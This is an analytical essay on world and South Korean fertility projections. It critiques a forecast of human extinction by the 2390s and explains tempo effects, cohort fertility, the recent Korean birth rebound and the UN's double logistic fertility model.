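Surveys are better evidence against a TFR of 0.1. In 2008, Shanghai residents intended to have 1.07 children on average, and migrants to the city wanted about 1.3. In the European Union in 2011, 4 percent of people under 40 considered no children ideal and 10 percent considered one child ideal. These preferences can change, and the average intended number in Shanghai had been 2.04 in 1983. But that change was from two children to one, and a TFR of 0.1 would require nearly everyone to go from one to none. This would have to happen in Africa too, where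 Basten and colleagues noted that the decline in fertility had slowed or stalled in several countries.

### Why the conversion to a TFR is rough

The child-adult ratio includes men as well as women, leaves out babies who die before the count, and covers five years of births instead of one. It also treats all adults aged 15 to 44 alike, although women in their late twenties give birth far more often than women in their early forties.

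This last problem matters more as the population ages. In 2024 about 51 percent of adults aged 15 to 44 were between 20 and 34, the ages at which most births occur. In the projection that share falls to 43 percent by 2124, so the same child-adult ratio would imply a somewhat higher TFR. If only people aged 20 to 34 had children, the rough TFR for 2124 would be 0.57 instead of 0.48. This correction does not make the later values more plausible.

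The age mix has a larger effect on the 7.5 percent fall. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of children under five fell by 4.1 percent and the number of adults aged 15 to 44 rose by 3.7 percent, so nearly half of the fall in the ratio came from the increase in adults. But almost all of the additional adults were aged 15 to 19 or 35 to 44, and the number aged 20 to 34 hardly changed.

Dividing the children by the people aged 20 to 34 gives a fall of 4.4 percent every five years instead of 7.5. Weighting every age group by its share of births would give a figure in between. Swanson and Tayman call the influence of age structure "a fine point that does not substantively affect the projections". But with the smaller fall, the ratio would be at 64 percent of its present level after fifty years instead of 46 percent, and at 17 percent after two hundred years instead of 4.

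### One five-year window

The 7.5 percent is a single observation. The children counted in 2024 were born between 2019 and 2024, so the pandemic falls in the middle of the period whose trend is projected over the next 370 years. If some couples put off having a baby in those years, the ratio includes a tempo effect, and the projection repeats it every five years as if it were permanent. Data from only two dates can't show how large the effect was.

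The longer record gives some support to the assumed rate of decline, at least for the next few decades. Basten and colleagues put the world's TFR at 4.9 in the 1960s, and the UN estimates it at 2.25 for 2024, a fall of about 6.4 percent every five years. But that fall happened mostly because very large families became rare. An equally large percentage fall from here would require more women to have one child or none.

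The data are also unreliable. Swanson and Tayman cite research that found birth registration was only 77 percent complete across 194 countries, so statisticians have to estimate many of the missing births from surveys and models. The paper's three estimates of current world fertility, 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29, differ by up to 4 percent, more than half the fall that Swanson and Tayman extrapolate. An error of that size in either of the two counts would change the trend greatly.

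Such differences grow quickly. The forecast leaves 1,694 people alive in 2324 when run with Census Bureau data, but about 70,000 in 2325 when run with UN data, some forty times as many.

Swanson's follow-up, *A Regionally-Based Probabilistic Forecast of Human Extinction*, extrapolated the decline from 2020 to 2025 separately for five world regions and added margins of error. It forecasts that the last people will die in 2415. It also puts the world's population in 2300 between 767,400 and 997,400 with 66 percent confidence, a remarkably narrow range given that switching from one agency's data to another's had just changed a similar figure fortyfold. Like the margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 doomsday paper, these intervals can be right only if the assumed trend continues.

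In the forecast, Asia, where more than half of all people live now, is empty by 2280. Europe follows in 2295, the Americas in 2300 and Africa in 2360. After that, everyone alive lives in Oceania. The forecast apparently includes no migration to the empty continents. Because each region declines at its own rate, the one that declines most slowly eventually contains the whole population.

### The last few people

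Like the Japanese countdown, this projection needs a stopping rule, which is to round to whole people. By 2299 there are so few adults, and such a low child-adult ratio, that the expected number of young children rounds to zero. Everyone still alive then grows old, and extinction occurs when the last of them dies. The paper gives this date as 2394 in most places and 2399 in one.

Rounding affects the extinction date less here than in Japan's case, because the decline is so steep by the end that the population falls from 1,694 to four in fifty years. A different stopping rule would move the date by decades, but the assumed trend affects it much more.

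Still, average fertility is a poor guide to the future of a population of a few thousand. Some women would have four children and others none, and chance could end a family line even if average fertility were at replacement level. Fortune (2025) describes a study that modelled such random differences and concluded that a population needs 2.7 children per woman, instead of 2.1, to be safe from them. A tiny population with low fertility might therefore die out sooner than projected, but a few isolated families who wanted children could keep it going much longer.

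Swanson and Tayman consider how a collapsing society would affect death rates, but not how it would affect birth rates. In their forecast, birth rates keep falling by 7.5 percent every five years even as cities, pensions, paid careers and presumably contraceptive factories disappear. A commenter on a forum post titled *Below-replacement fertility is perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around* objects that present trends would have to continue long after depopulation had removed the conditions that produced them.

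### Groups with more children become a larger share

Even without such a change, there is reason to doubt that an average can fall at a constant rate for centuries. People who have more children contribute more people to the next generation, and if those children also have larger families than other people do, the average rises.

Suppose 95 percent of a population has a TFR of 1.2 and the other 5 percent has a TFR of 3.0. Each group keeps its fertility, all children stay in the group they were born into, and replacement level is 2.1. Starting with a generation of 1,000 people, the following generations look like this:

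| Generation | Small-family group | Large-family group | Total | Average TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 543 | 71 | 614 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 310 | 102 | 412 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 177 | 146 | 323 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 101 | 208 | 310 | 2.41 |

After three generations the average is about 2.0, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Generations shrink by more than two thirds before they start to grow again. For the first ninety years, the totals alone would suggest that the population was heading for extinction.

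The weak point of this example is its assumption that nobody leaves the large-family group. Geruso and Spears stress that many children do leave. Suppose that 40 percent of the children born into the group go on to live like everyone else. Of the three children each woman has on average, only 1.8 then stay, which is below replacement, so the large-family group shrinks as well. After three generations it makes up 12 percent of the population, and the average TFR has risen only to 1.42.

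In the long run, the large-family group settles at a third of the population, the average settles at 1.8 children per woman, and the population shrinks by 14 percent each generation. The large-family group can grow only if fewer than 30 percent of its children leave it.

Departures can therefore turn a recovery into a permanent decline. But even in this version the average TFR rises and then levels off, while in Swanson and Tayman's projection it falls towards zero.

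The projection holds despite this objection only if fertility falls in every group, including those with the largest families. If both groups' fertility fell by 7.5 percent every five years, the shift towards the large-family group could raise the average by a factor of 2.3 at most, from 1.29 to 3.0 before accounting for the general decline. That would delay the decline by about 54 years. For the objection to hold, fertility has to stop falling in only one group, provided enough of its children stay in the group. Nobody knows whether such a group will exist in two hundred years.

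### How strongly children follow their parents

In real populations, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is positive but weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of British upper-class families in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

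*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites Danish data with a larger effect. Among people born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 percent with four or more siblings had 15.1 percent of the children born to that cohort by the end of 1994. The parents were only about 26 by then, so part of the difference may be that people from large families have children earlier.

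Collins and Page built this resemblance into a projection, assuming that genes account for 30 percent of the variation in family size. Most estimates from twin and family studies in low-fertility countries are between 20 and 40 percent. Their mechanism works because the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If nine women have no children and one has ten, the average is one child per woman, but every child grows up in a family of ten children.

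Under the distribution that Collins and Page assume, the average child always comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. If women have 1.5 children on average, the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. When 30 percent of that difference passes to the next generation, average fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation.

Applying this to countries that have completed their fertility decline raises the world's TFR at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and the population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. Europe's TFR reaches 2.46 instead of 1.83, and North America's 2.67 instead of 1.85.

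The rule implies that fertility in low-fertility countries should rise by about 0.05 every five years, but so far it has fallen. The American TFR is down to about 1.6, and Norway's was 1.48 in 2025. The rule also extrapolates without limit, like the forecasts it is meant to correct. It adds 0.3 children per generation, so a country at 1.5 today would be at 4.5 in three hundred years. Collins and Page say that cultural change could delay or slow the recovery, and that they assumed no new ways of life that reduce fertility would emerge.

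The outcome may depend mainly on that assumption. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled fertility decline as the spread of new lifestyles that people pick up from their parents and others around them. With a single new lifestyle, fertility falls as people adopt it, then recovers because those who still prefer large families have more children. But if new lifestyles keep arriving quickly, fertility can stay low. According to a review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Kolk and colleagues' first model started with 80 percent of people preferring few children, yet large families eventually took over when children closely followed their parents' preferences.

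The twentieth century looks more like the version in which new lifestyles keep arriving. Effective contraception, women's careers and a steep fall in child mortality all came within a few generations. The link between parents' and children's family sizes may also be weakening in places. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after adjusting for social background, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s, although most studies of other rich countries found it stable or growing.

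*Aggregating the Fertility Transition* reports that in 40 developing countries, the changing mix of families first contributed to the fall in fertility and later slowed it. This is consistent with an effect that is real but too weak to stop a decline within a few decades. Swanson and Tayman's projection covers twelve or more generations, which gives the effect much more time to act, but their method leaves it out.

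### Low fertility for ever

Swanson and Tayman have a better argument for extinction than extrapolating their trend. The world's total fertility rate in 2100 is 1.84 in the UN's medium projection and 1.81 in the Census Bureau's. If either rate then stayed the same forever, the population would eventually reach zero, so anyone who accepts these projections and sees no reason for fertility to recover later must also accept that humanity will die out.

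The arithmetic is correct. The premise that worldwide fertility will be below replacement also has support, because Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that it may be already. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. If this is right, there is no obvious reason for this pressure on birth rates to go away.

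A birth rate that settles at a low level shrinks the population much more slowly than one that keeps falling. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* quotes a projection in which the world's TFR settles at 1.2, far below the UN's figure. That projection still has 500 million people alive in 2380, when Swanson and Tayman's has only a few.

Basten and colleagues calculated what would happen if the whole world's total fertility rate fell to 0.75 by 2050, close to the rates in several large Chinese cities. About 150 million people would be left in 2200, and a few million in 2300.

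The table compares the dates when the world's population would fall below 10,000. The second and third dates come from *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which fitted a different curve to past fertility rates and found that it levelled off at about 1.35. The fourth starts from Basten and colleagues' population projection for 2300 and applies the steady rate of decline for a TFR of 1.5. The last does the same with the UN's projection for 2100.

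| Assumption about world fertility | Fewer than 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Child-adult ratio falls 7.5% every five years | about 2310 |
| TFR of 0.6 for ever | 2434 |
| TFR levels off at 1.35 | about 3000 |
| TFR of 1.5 for ever | about 3300 |
| TFR of 1.84 for ever | after 5000 |

Even if the worldwide TFR stayed permanently at 0.6, lower than any country has recorded, extinction would take more than a century longer than the extrapolated trend implies. At the UN's 1.84, it would take thousands of years, which is much closer to Gee's ten thousand years than to the 2394 date Swanson and Tayman proposed instead.

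Anyone who expects extinction from a TFR of 1.84 only has to assume that fertility will never again stay above replacement level for long, but that assumption has to hold for about a hundred generations. The countries with the longest record of low fertility have had it for two or three generations.

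## South Korea: record low fertility and the rise since 2024

In 2014, researchers at South Korea's National Assembly Research Service calculated that the country would have no people left in 2750. According to Quartz, their simulation kept the total fertility rate (TFR) at the previous year's level, 1.19 children per woman, rather than assuming further decline.

BIV's *South Korea* projects that the population will fall from 50 million to 40 million in 2056, 20 million in 2100, 3 million in 2200 and 1 million in 2256. It puts Seoul's last birth in 2505.

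Between 2100 and 2200 the projected population shrinks by about 1.9 percent a year, the steady rate for a TFR of 1.19 and 30-year generations. At that pace nearly 90 people would still be alive in 2750, so the final zero must come from rounding or some other stopping rule, as in the Japanese countdown.

Over the next decade, fertility fell below the constant rate assumed in the simulation. The TFR dropped below 1 for the first time in 2018 and reached 0.72 in 2023, 40 percent lower than in the simulation. The OECD economist Pareliussen calculates in *Korea's Unborn Future* that at 0.72, 100 people in the parents' generation have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. If that rate lasted, the population would eventually halve every 19 years, compared with every 37 years at 1.19.

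Anyone who extended the decline in 2023 would have predicted a much worse outcome than the simulation did. *Ultra-low fertility in South Korea* (Yoo and Sobotka, 2018) gives a total fertility rate of 1.23 for 2015. A straight line from that rate to the 0.72 recorded in 2023 reaches zero in 2034. Instead, the rate rose to 0.75 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 and 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026.

The same exercise would have failed in earlier decades too. The next table uses Yoo and Sobotka's figures up to 2015 and official figures after that.

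| Line through | Result of extending it | Actual TFR |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 (1.70) and 2005 (1.10) | 0.50 in 2015, zero in 2023 | 1.23 in 2015, 0.72 in 2023 |
| 2005 (1.10) and 2015 (1.23) | about 1.3 in 2023 | 0.72 in 2023 |
| 2015 (1.23) and 2023 (0.72) | 0.59 in 2025, zero in 2034 | 0.80 in 2025 |

The first line reaches zero in the year South Korea's fertility fell to its record low of 0.72 children per woman. The second line rises, so a forecast based on it in 2015 would have missed the whole decline that followed. These reversals happen partly because the total fertility rate (TFR) depends on when women have children as well as how many they have.

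### How delay lowers the total fertility rate

Suppose every woman in a country has one child, on her 30th birthday, and 100,000 women turn 30 each year. The country has 100,000 births a year and a TFR of 1. Then women start to wait longer, and the average age at birth rises by 0.2 years each year, from 30 to 31 over five years.

1. At the start of the five years, the women giving birth are just turning 30.
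2. At the end, the women giving birth are just turning 31. They turned 30 a year earlier, at the end of the fourth year.
3. The five years therefore contain only the births of women who turned 30 in the first four years. That makes 400,000 births instead of 500,000.
4. The TFR is 0.8 throughout the five years, although every woman still has one child.
5. When the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 1.

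This fall in the TFR, called the tempo effect, lasts only as long as the average age at childbirth keeps rising. The TFR then returns to 1, which can look like a recovery in fertility even though no one has decided to have more children. The return does not make up for the 100,000 missing births. The TFR would go above 1 only if women started having their children earlier again.

In 1998 the demographers Bongaarts and Feeney proposed a simple correction:

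adjusted TFR = TFR / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the yearly rise in mothers' average age, in years. In the invented country, the correction gives 0.8 / (1 − 0.2) = 1, the number of children women there actually have.

South Korea's figures for 2025 are the same. The average age of mothers rose by 0.2 years to 33.8, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and the TFR was 0.80, so the adjusted rate is about 1.0. This estimate is rough because the published rise of 0.2 is rounded. The actual rise could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which gives an adjusted rate between 0.94 and 1.07.

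Delay alone cannot keep the TFR at zero for long. The formula gives a TFR of zero only if *r* is 1, meaning that all women are postponing births and the average age at childbirth rises by a full year every year. After sixteen years of this, women who are now 33.8 would be nearly 50.

### Delay in South Korea since the 1980s

Yoo and Sobotka measured the tempo effect in South Korea from 1981 to 2015, as the average age at first birth rose from 24.7 to 30.9. Their method extends the correction by treating first, second and later births separately and accounting for how many women have not yet had each one. The table compares their results with the cohort fertility of the women who were at the average age of childbearing in each year.

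| Year | TFR | Adjusted TFR | Cohort fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.70 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| 2002 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| 2005 | 1.10 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| 2009 | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 2015 | 1.23 | 1.52 | not yet complete |

The TFR greatly understated how many children these women would have. In 2002, when the tempo effect was largest, the TFR was 0.54 below the adjusted rate. The adjusted rate was within 0.1 of cohort fertility in all four years, which is good evidence that the adjustment corrected for a real effect.

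Between 1995 and 2005 the TFR fell by 0.60 and the adjusted rate by 0.32, so almost half of the TFR's decline came from women delaying births. Over the next ten years the TFR rose by 0.13 because the tempo effect was shrinking, but the adjusted rate kept falling, as women were still having fewer children. Both the fall and the recovery in the TFR therefore misrepresented the change in the number of children per woman.

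### Limits of the adjustment

Bongaarts and Feeney's formula is exact when all births shift to later ages together and the spread of ages stays the same. In practice the spread often changes, for instance when some women continue to have children in their twenties and others wait until their late thirties. Kohler and Philipov (1999) showed that the adjusted rate is then biased and extended the formula to allow for changes in the spread.

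Another problem is that the average age at birth can change even if nobody changes her timing. In 2025, South Korean women had their first child at 33.2 on average, their second at 34.7 and their third at 35.8, so the average over all births falls if more women have a first child. Bongaarts and Feeney therefore applied the correction to each birth order separately and added up the results. The rough calculation for 2025 does not do this. Even with separate corrections, the formula does not account for how many women are still childless or have only one child. Partly for these reasons, the simple adjusted rate often jumps from one year to the next in ways that are hard to interpret.

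The formula's most serious limitation for forecasting is that it cannot show whether women who are postponing a child will eventually have one. Pareliussen describes early studies of South Korea that found falling birth rates among women in their twenties and rising rates among women in their thirties. The researchers concluded that couples were having about as many children as before, only later, and that birth rates were bound to catch up. They were wrong, because some of the delayed births never happened.

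Cohort fertility settles the question, though only decades later. Pareliussen's figures for South Korean women are:

| Women born in | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 1.95 |
| 1966–70 | 1.89 |
| 1971–75 | 1.69 |
| 1976–80 | 1.51 |
| 1981–85 | 1.34 |
| 1986–90 | 1.06 |

The last two figures are partly estimates, because these women can still have children. For the ages they have not reached, Pareliussen used the birth rates of the women born five years before them. This probably makes the last figure a little too low. Women born in 1981–85 were 35 to 39 in 2020, when that age group had 42.3 births per 1,000 women. Women born in 1986–90 were the same age in 2025, when the rate was 52.1. If the difference lasted for all five years, it would add about 0.05 children per woman.

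That is far too little to close the gap with older women, so most of the decline in these figures is a real fall in family size. The decline also went further than demographers expected. Yoo and Sobotka wrote that the TFR was unlikely to recover much above 1.4, a more cautious view than the government's target of 1.5 by 2020, but the TFR was 0.92 in 2019.

### Why an average of zero is hard to reach

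The average number of children per woman is the share of women who become mothers multiplied by the average number of children per mother:

*F* = *m* × *k*

Every mother has at least one child, so *k* cannot be less than 1. *F* can therefore reach zero only if *m* does, which would mean that no woman has a child.

Lee and Zeman (2024), in *Childlessness in Korea*, used census data to compare women at age 40. The share with no children rose from 7.2 percent of those born in 1965 to 26.7 percent of those born in 1980. Most of the increase came from women who had never married, whose share rose from 4.7 to 18.9 percent. The share who had married but had no children rose from 2.5 to 7.8 percent.

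These figures can be combined with Pareliussen's. Both birth years lie on the border between two of his groups, and averaging the neighbouring groups gives cohort fertility of about 1.92 for women born in 1965 and 1.43 for women born in 1980. Dividing by the share of mothers gives:

| Born in | Share who are mothers | Children per mother | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 93% | 2.1 | 1.92 |
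| 1980 | 73% | 1.9 | 1.43 |

The average number of children per woman fell by 0.5, mostly because fewer women had children. Mothers had nearly as many children as before. How much each change contributed is approximate, because Lee and Zeman left out divorced and widowed women and the averages for the border years are estimates.

Fewer than 5 percent of South Korean births occur outside marriage, so the share of women who marry strongly affects this calculation. Of the women born in 1980, 81 percent had married, and about 90 percent of those women were mothers. If the share who marry fell by half and nothing else changed, the average would drop from 1.43 to about 0.71 children per woman, close to the record low of 2023.

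The next table shows how many women would have no children at different averages. The answer depends on how many children the mothers have.

| Average children per woman | One child per mother | 1.5 per mother | 1.9 per mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | impossible | 5% childless | 25% childless |
| 0.80 | 20% | 47% | 58% |
| 0.72 | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

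Even if South Korea's 2023 fertility rate of 0.72 children per woman lasted, between 38 and 72 percent of women would become mothers. These percentages do not describe any actual generation, because the 2023 rate includes a tempo effect, a distortion caused by changes in when women have children. On a straight line to zero in 2034, the rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 in less than five years, and a lasting rate of 0.10 would leave at least nine in ten women childless.

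Fertility can fall from 1.43 to 0.72 births per woman because many people who would once have married stay single. Further declines would have to come increasingly from people who still marry, who are probably more committed to having a family.

Survey evidence also makes zero look unlikely. According to Pareliussen, South Koreans' ideal number of children settled at around two during the family planning campaigns of the 1960s and 1970s and is still about two. He thinks obstacles keep people from having that many. Mothers lose about 66 percent of their labour income in the long run, mainly because many leave work, and parents spend roughly a tenth of their disposable income on private tutoring. For births to fall to zero, such obstacles would have to stop every couple from having children, including those with secure jobs and grandparents nearby.

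The surveys are poor evidence for a recovery, though, because they measure ideals rather than plans, and the ideal stayed near two children while the TFR fell from 2.1 in 1983 to 0.72. Yoo and Sobotka also cite research showing that after 1997, married women became much less likely to think that a couple should have a child. *Tracking the decline of first marriage in South Korea* (Yoo 2026) separates later marriage from a real decline in marriage between 1993 and 2023. According to N-IUSSP's summary of the evidence, *Not just later*, delay is only part of the change. More people now remain single into their forties, a trend that began long before the pandemic.

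### The rise since July 2024

Every month since July 2024 has had more births than the same month a year earlier. Births rose 6.7 percent in 2025, to 254,300, the largest percentage rise in 18 years, according to 서울신문's *출생아 18년 만에 최대 증가… 다둥이 정책이 인구 절벽 막는다* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, they rose another 14.3 percent, to 218,896. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that this was the fastest growth since records began in 1981. If the trend continues, the total fertility rate for 2026 will be about 0.9, the highest since 2019.

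The Ministry of Data and Statistics attributes the increase in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties, and more positive attitudes to having children.

Almost all of the increase in births comes from higher birth rates, not from the number of people in their thirties. South Korea does have a fairly large generation at the main childbearing ages. Pareliussen counts 1.65 million women born in 1991–95, 9 percent more than in the group before them. But the TFR does not depend on the number of women, so if the extra women were driving the increase, births would be growing much faster than the TFR. Instead, both rose by nearly 7 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, births rose by 12.1 percent and the TFR by about 11 percent, from 0.81 to 0.90.

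Those higher rates are among women in their thirties. According to *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (김, 2026), the rate at ages 30 to 34 was 87.4 births per 1,000 women in September 2026, up by 8.6 in a year, and the rate at 35 to 39 was 64.5, up by 8.4. Because each age group spans five years, the two increases are multiplied by five, and together they account for 0.085 of the 0.10 rise in September's TFR.

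An increase in marriages is the most plausible cause of the rise, since nearly all births follow a marriage. But such an increase can be temporary. Many couples put off their weddings in 2020 and 2021, which reduced births in the next few years and made the 2023 record low even lower. Pareliussen expects at least part of the rise to be these couples catching up. The TFR has also returned only to about its 2019 level, when it was already falling fast.

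A shrinking tempo effect could be just as important. Lee and Zeman report that the average age at first birth rose from 26.2 in 1993 to 32.9 in 2022, about 0.23 years a year. Over the next three years it rose only to 33.2, about 0.1 years a year. Under Bongaarts and Feeney's formula, that slowdown alone would raise the rate of first births by about 17 percent, even if the share of women who eventually became mothers did not rise. If the average age stopped rising, the increase would be 30 percent. The TFR rose by 11 percent from 2023 to 2025, and by 25 percent from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026.

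A change in timing probably doesn't explain the whole rise, although in principle it could, as it explains the smaller one between 2005 and 2015. The average age of all mothers still rose by 0.2 years in 2025, and in September 2026 the birth rate grew faster among women aged 35 to 39 than among those aged 30 to 34, so women are still having children later and later. Because the average ages are rounded to a tenth of a year, their rise may have slowed by more or less than it appears.

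The number of second and later children might help separate these explanations. Couples who delayed their wedding will often have a first child soon after it, whereas a lasting change in attitudes should also lead to more second children. 서울신문 reports that first births account for most of the increase in 2025. 이데일리's *출생아 25개월 연속 증가…합계출산율 0.9명 턱밑* (2026) says it is too early to tell whether South Korea has reached a structural turning point or is seeing the effect of a period with many marriages.

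First children made up 63.4 percent of births in September 2026, up 0.8 percentage points from a year earlier. That works out to about 14 percent more first births than in September 2025 and about 10 percent more second and later births. First births accounted for roughly 70 percent of the increase. The growth in second and later births is modest evidence that the rise involves more than delayed weddings, but the figures cover only one month, and some of the second children may have older siblings whose births were delayed.

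### Fewer marriages in September 2026

In July 2026 there were 22,282 marriages, 9.3 percent more than a year earlier and the most for any July since 2015, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's July births hit 7-year high amid growing marriages* (2026). Marriages were then down 1.2 percent from a year earlier in August and 11.7 percent in September, when there were 16,299. They fell by 0.8 percent for the third quarter, the first quarterly fall in almost three years, according to 星島日報's *南韓出生人數增幅創紀錄 生育率8年來首回0.9* (2026).

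A continued fall in marriages would probably end the rise in births within a few years. But much of the September decline is due to the timing of the Chuseok harvest holiday. Statisticians count a marriage in the month when the couple registers it, and offices close for Chuseok. The holiday was in September in 2026 and in October in 2025, so couples had fewer days to register in September 2026 than a year earlier. The government had also announced financial support for newlyweds starting in 2027, which gave couples a reason to wait.

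The comparison was also with an unusually good month, as marriages in September 2025 were up 20.1 percent from a year earlier. Working back from these percentages gives about 15,400 marriages in September 2024, so the September 2026 figure was still 6 percent higher than two years before.

In the third quarter, first marriages increased for both men and women. Remarriages, which are less likely to lead to a first child, fell by 11.2 percent among men and 13.9 percent among women. All this makes the 11.7 percent fall weak evidence of a new downturn.

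However, marriages rose by only 3.4 percent over the first nine months of 2026, a period long enough to smooth out most holiday effects, while births rose by 14.3 percent. Unless marriage growth speeds up again or couples have more children each, the growth in births should slow. The October figures may not make the trend much clearer, because couples waiting for the newlywed support would register their marriages only in 2027.

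### A shrinking population with rising births

South Korea had 25,113 births and 29,818 deaths in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026). The natural decrease of 4,705 people was the smallest for any September since 2021. Over the first nine months, deaths exceeded births by 48,975.

Matching the deaths that month would have taken 19 percent more births, or a TFR of about 1.13 instead of 0.95. The TFR needed will rise, because deaths were up by 6 percent in a year and the number of potential mothers is about to drop. Pareliussen counts 1.21 million women born in 2001–05, 27 percent fewer than in the generation now in its early thirties. When these women reach their early thirties in ten years, the birth rate for that age group would have to be 37 percent higher than now to produce the same number of babies.

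Regional differences within South Korea show that the current TFR is a poor guide to whether births exceed deaths. In 2025, Seoul had the lowest TFR of any region, 0.63, and South Jeolla Province had the highest, 1.09. But Seoul had 279 more births than deaths in September 2026, and a natural increase in every quarter of that year so far. South Jeolla was not among the five regions where births exceeded deaths. Age structure helps explain the difference, because Seoul has many young adults and South Jeolla has few.

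Even a strong recovery in fertility would not stop the population decline soon. In a simple model from Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026), the population stays near its present 52 million only if the TFR rises to at least 2.1 by 2050 and stays there. The model uses the UN's assumptions for migration and life expectancy. If the TFR kept rising by 0.09 children per woman a year, as it did over the past year, it would reach 2.1 by 2040, but this extrapolation is no more reliable as a forecast than the one that reached zero in 2034.

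### Official forecasts of a recovery

South Korea's statistics office repeatedly made the opposite mistake to extrapolating a decline. An October 2023 report by the National Assembly Budget Office, described in the Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'...*, found that the statistics office had always projected that the TFR would reach a low point and then rise. Since 2015 the actual rate had always been lower than projected.

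An older projection, for 2010 to 2060, was much further off. It put the TFR for 2022 at 1.37 in its middle scenario and 1.00 in its low scenario, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual rate was 0.78, below even the low scenario.

The Budget Office suggested planning for a total fertility rate that stays at 0.70. On that assumption, the number of children under 15 falls from 6.32 million in 2020 to 3.18 million in 2040, which is 1.25 million fewer than the statistics office expected.

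Two months later the statistics office was more pessimistic, expecting the TFR to fall to 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). Its main projection then had the TFR recovering slowly to 1.08 in 2072, while its worst case had it falling to 0.59 in 2026 (KTVZ, *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*). Births started to rise seven months after the projection was published.

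| Projection | Expected TFR | Actual TFR |
|---|---|---|
| For 2010–2060 | 1.37 in 2022 | 0.78 in 2022 |
| Made in 2016 | a rise from 2017 | below 1 in 2018 |
| Made in 2019 | a low of 0.86 in 2021, then a rise | 0.78 in 2022 |
| Made in 2021 | a low of 0.70 in 2024, then a rise | a low of 0.72 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 |
| Made in 2023 | 0.65 in 2025 | 0.80 in 2025 |

The 2021 projection was nearly right about how low the fertility rate would fall and when, and the office replaced it shortly before the rate began to rise. This accuracy is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because forecasters who keep predicting a recovery and move the date each time it fails to arrive will be right when one finally comes.

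The errors also differ in size, from 0.59 too high for 2022 in the oldest projection to 0.15 too low for 2025 in the latest. But the first error built up over more than a decade and the second over only two years, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether optimism or pessimism is the safer assumption.

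## The United Nations projections: does fertility level off?

South Korean officials projected a recovery in fertility several times before one came. UN demographers also expect fertility to recover where it is very low, but only slightly. *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition as of September 2026 from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), projects that the world's total fertility rate (TFR) will fall from 2.25 in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and still be 10.2 billion at the end of the century.

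### How the UN model slows a decline

Since 2010, UN demographers have projected fertility with a statistical model that Alkema and colleagues described in a 2011 paper. According to *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022), which updates the method, the model divides each country's fertility history into three phases. Fertility is high in phase I, falls in phase II and fluctuates at a low level in phase III. Every country has left phase I, so the model covers only phases II and III.

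In phase II, the speed of the decline depends on how high fertility still is:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − *g*(*f*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ

Next year's TFR is this year's TFR, minus the fall expected at that level, plus a random disturbance *ε*. The expected fall, *g*, is a "double logistic" function, which means one S-shaped curve minus another. In simplified notation:

*g*(*f*) = *d* × [1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*f* − *L*))) − 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*f* − *H*)))]

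The decline speeds up as fertility falls past a high level *H*, continues at nearly *d* children per woman per year, and slows around a lower level *L*. The numbers *a* and *b* set how abrupt these changes are.

An invented country shows the effect. Let *d* be 0.12, *H* 6, *L* 2.5, and both *a* and *b* 2.

| TFR | Expected fall in a year |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.060 |
| 5.0 | 0.105 |
| 4.0 | 0.112 |
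| 3.0 | 0.087 |
| 2.0 | 0.032 |
| 1.5 | 0.014 |
| 1.0 | 0.006 |

If this country's TFR kept falling at the pace it has at 3.0, it would reach zero in 34 years. Under the double logistic function, the TFR takes about 18 years to fall from 3.0 to 2.0 and is still around 1.6 after 34 years. Falling from 1.5 to 1.0 takes another 57 years.

Once a country is in phase III, a different equation applies. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) gives it for five-year steps, and for single years it becomes

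*f*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *ρ*(*f*ₜ − *μ*) + *ε*ₜ

Here *μ* is the country's long-run TFR. Each year the gap between the TFR and *μ* shrinks to a fraction *ρ* of its previous size, and a new disturbance pushes the TFR up or down. If *μ* is 1.6, *ρ* is 0.97 and the TFR is 1.2, the expected TFR is 1.4 after 23 years and 1.5 after 46. This equation produces the rebound in the UN's projections because the expected TFR rises in any phase III country that is below its long-run level.

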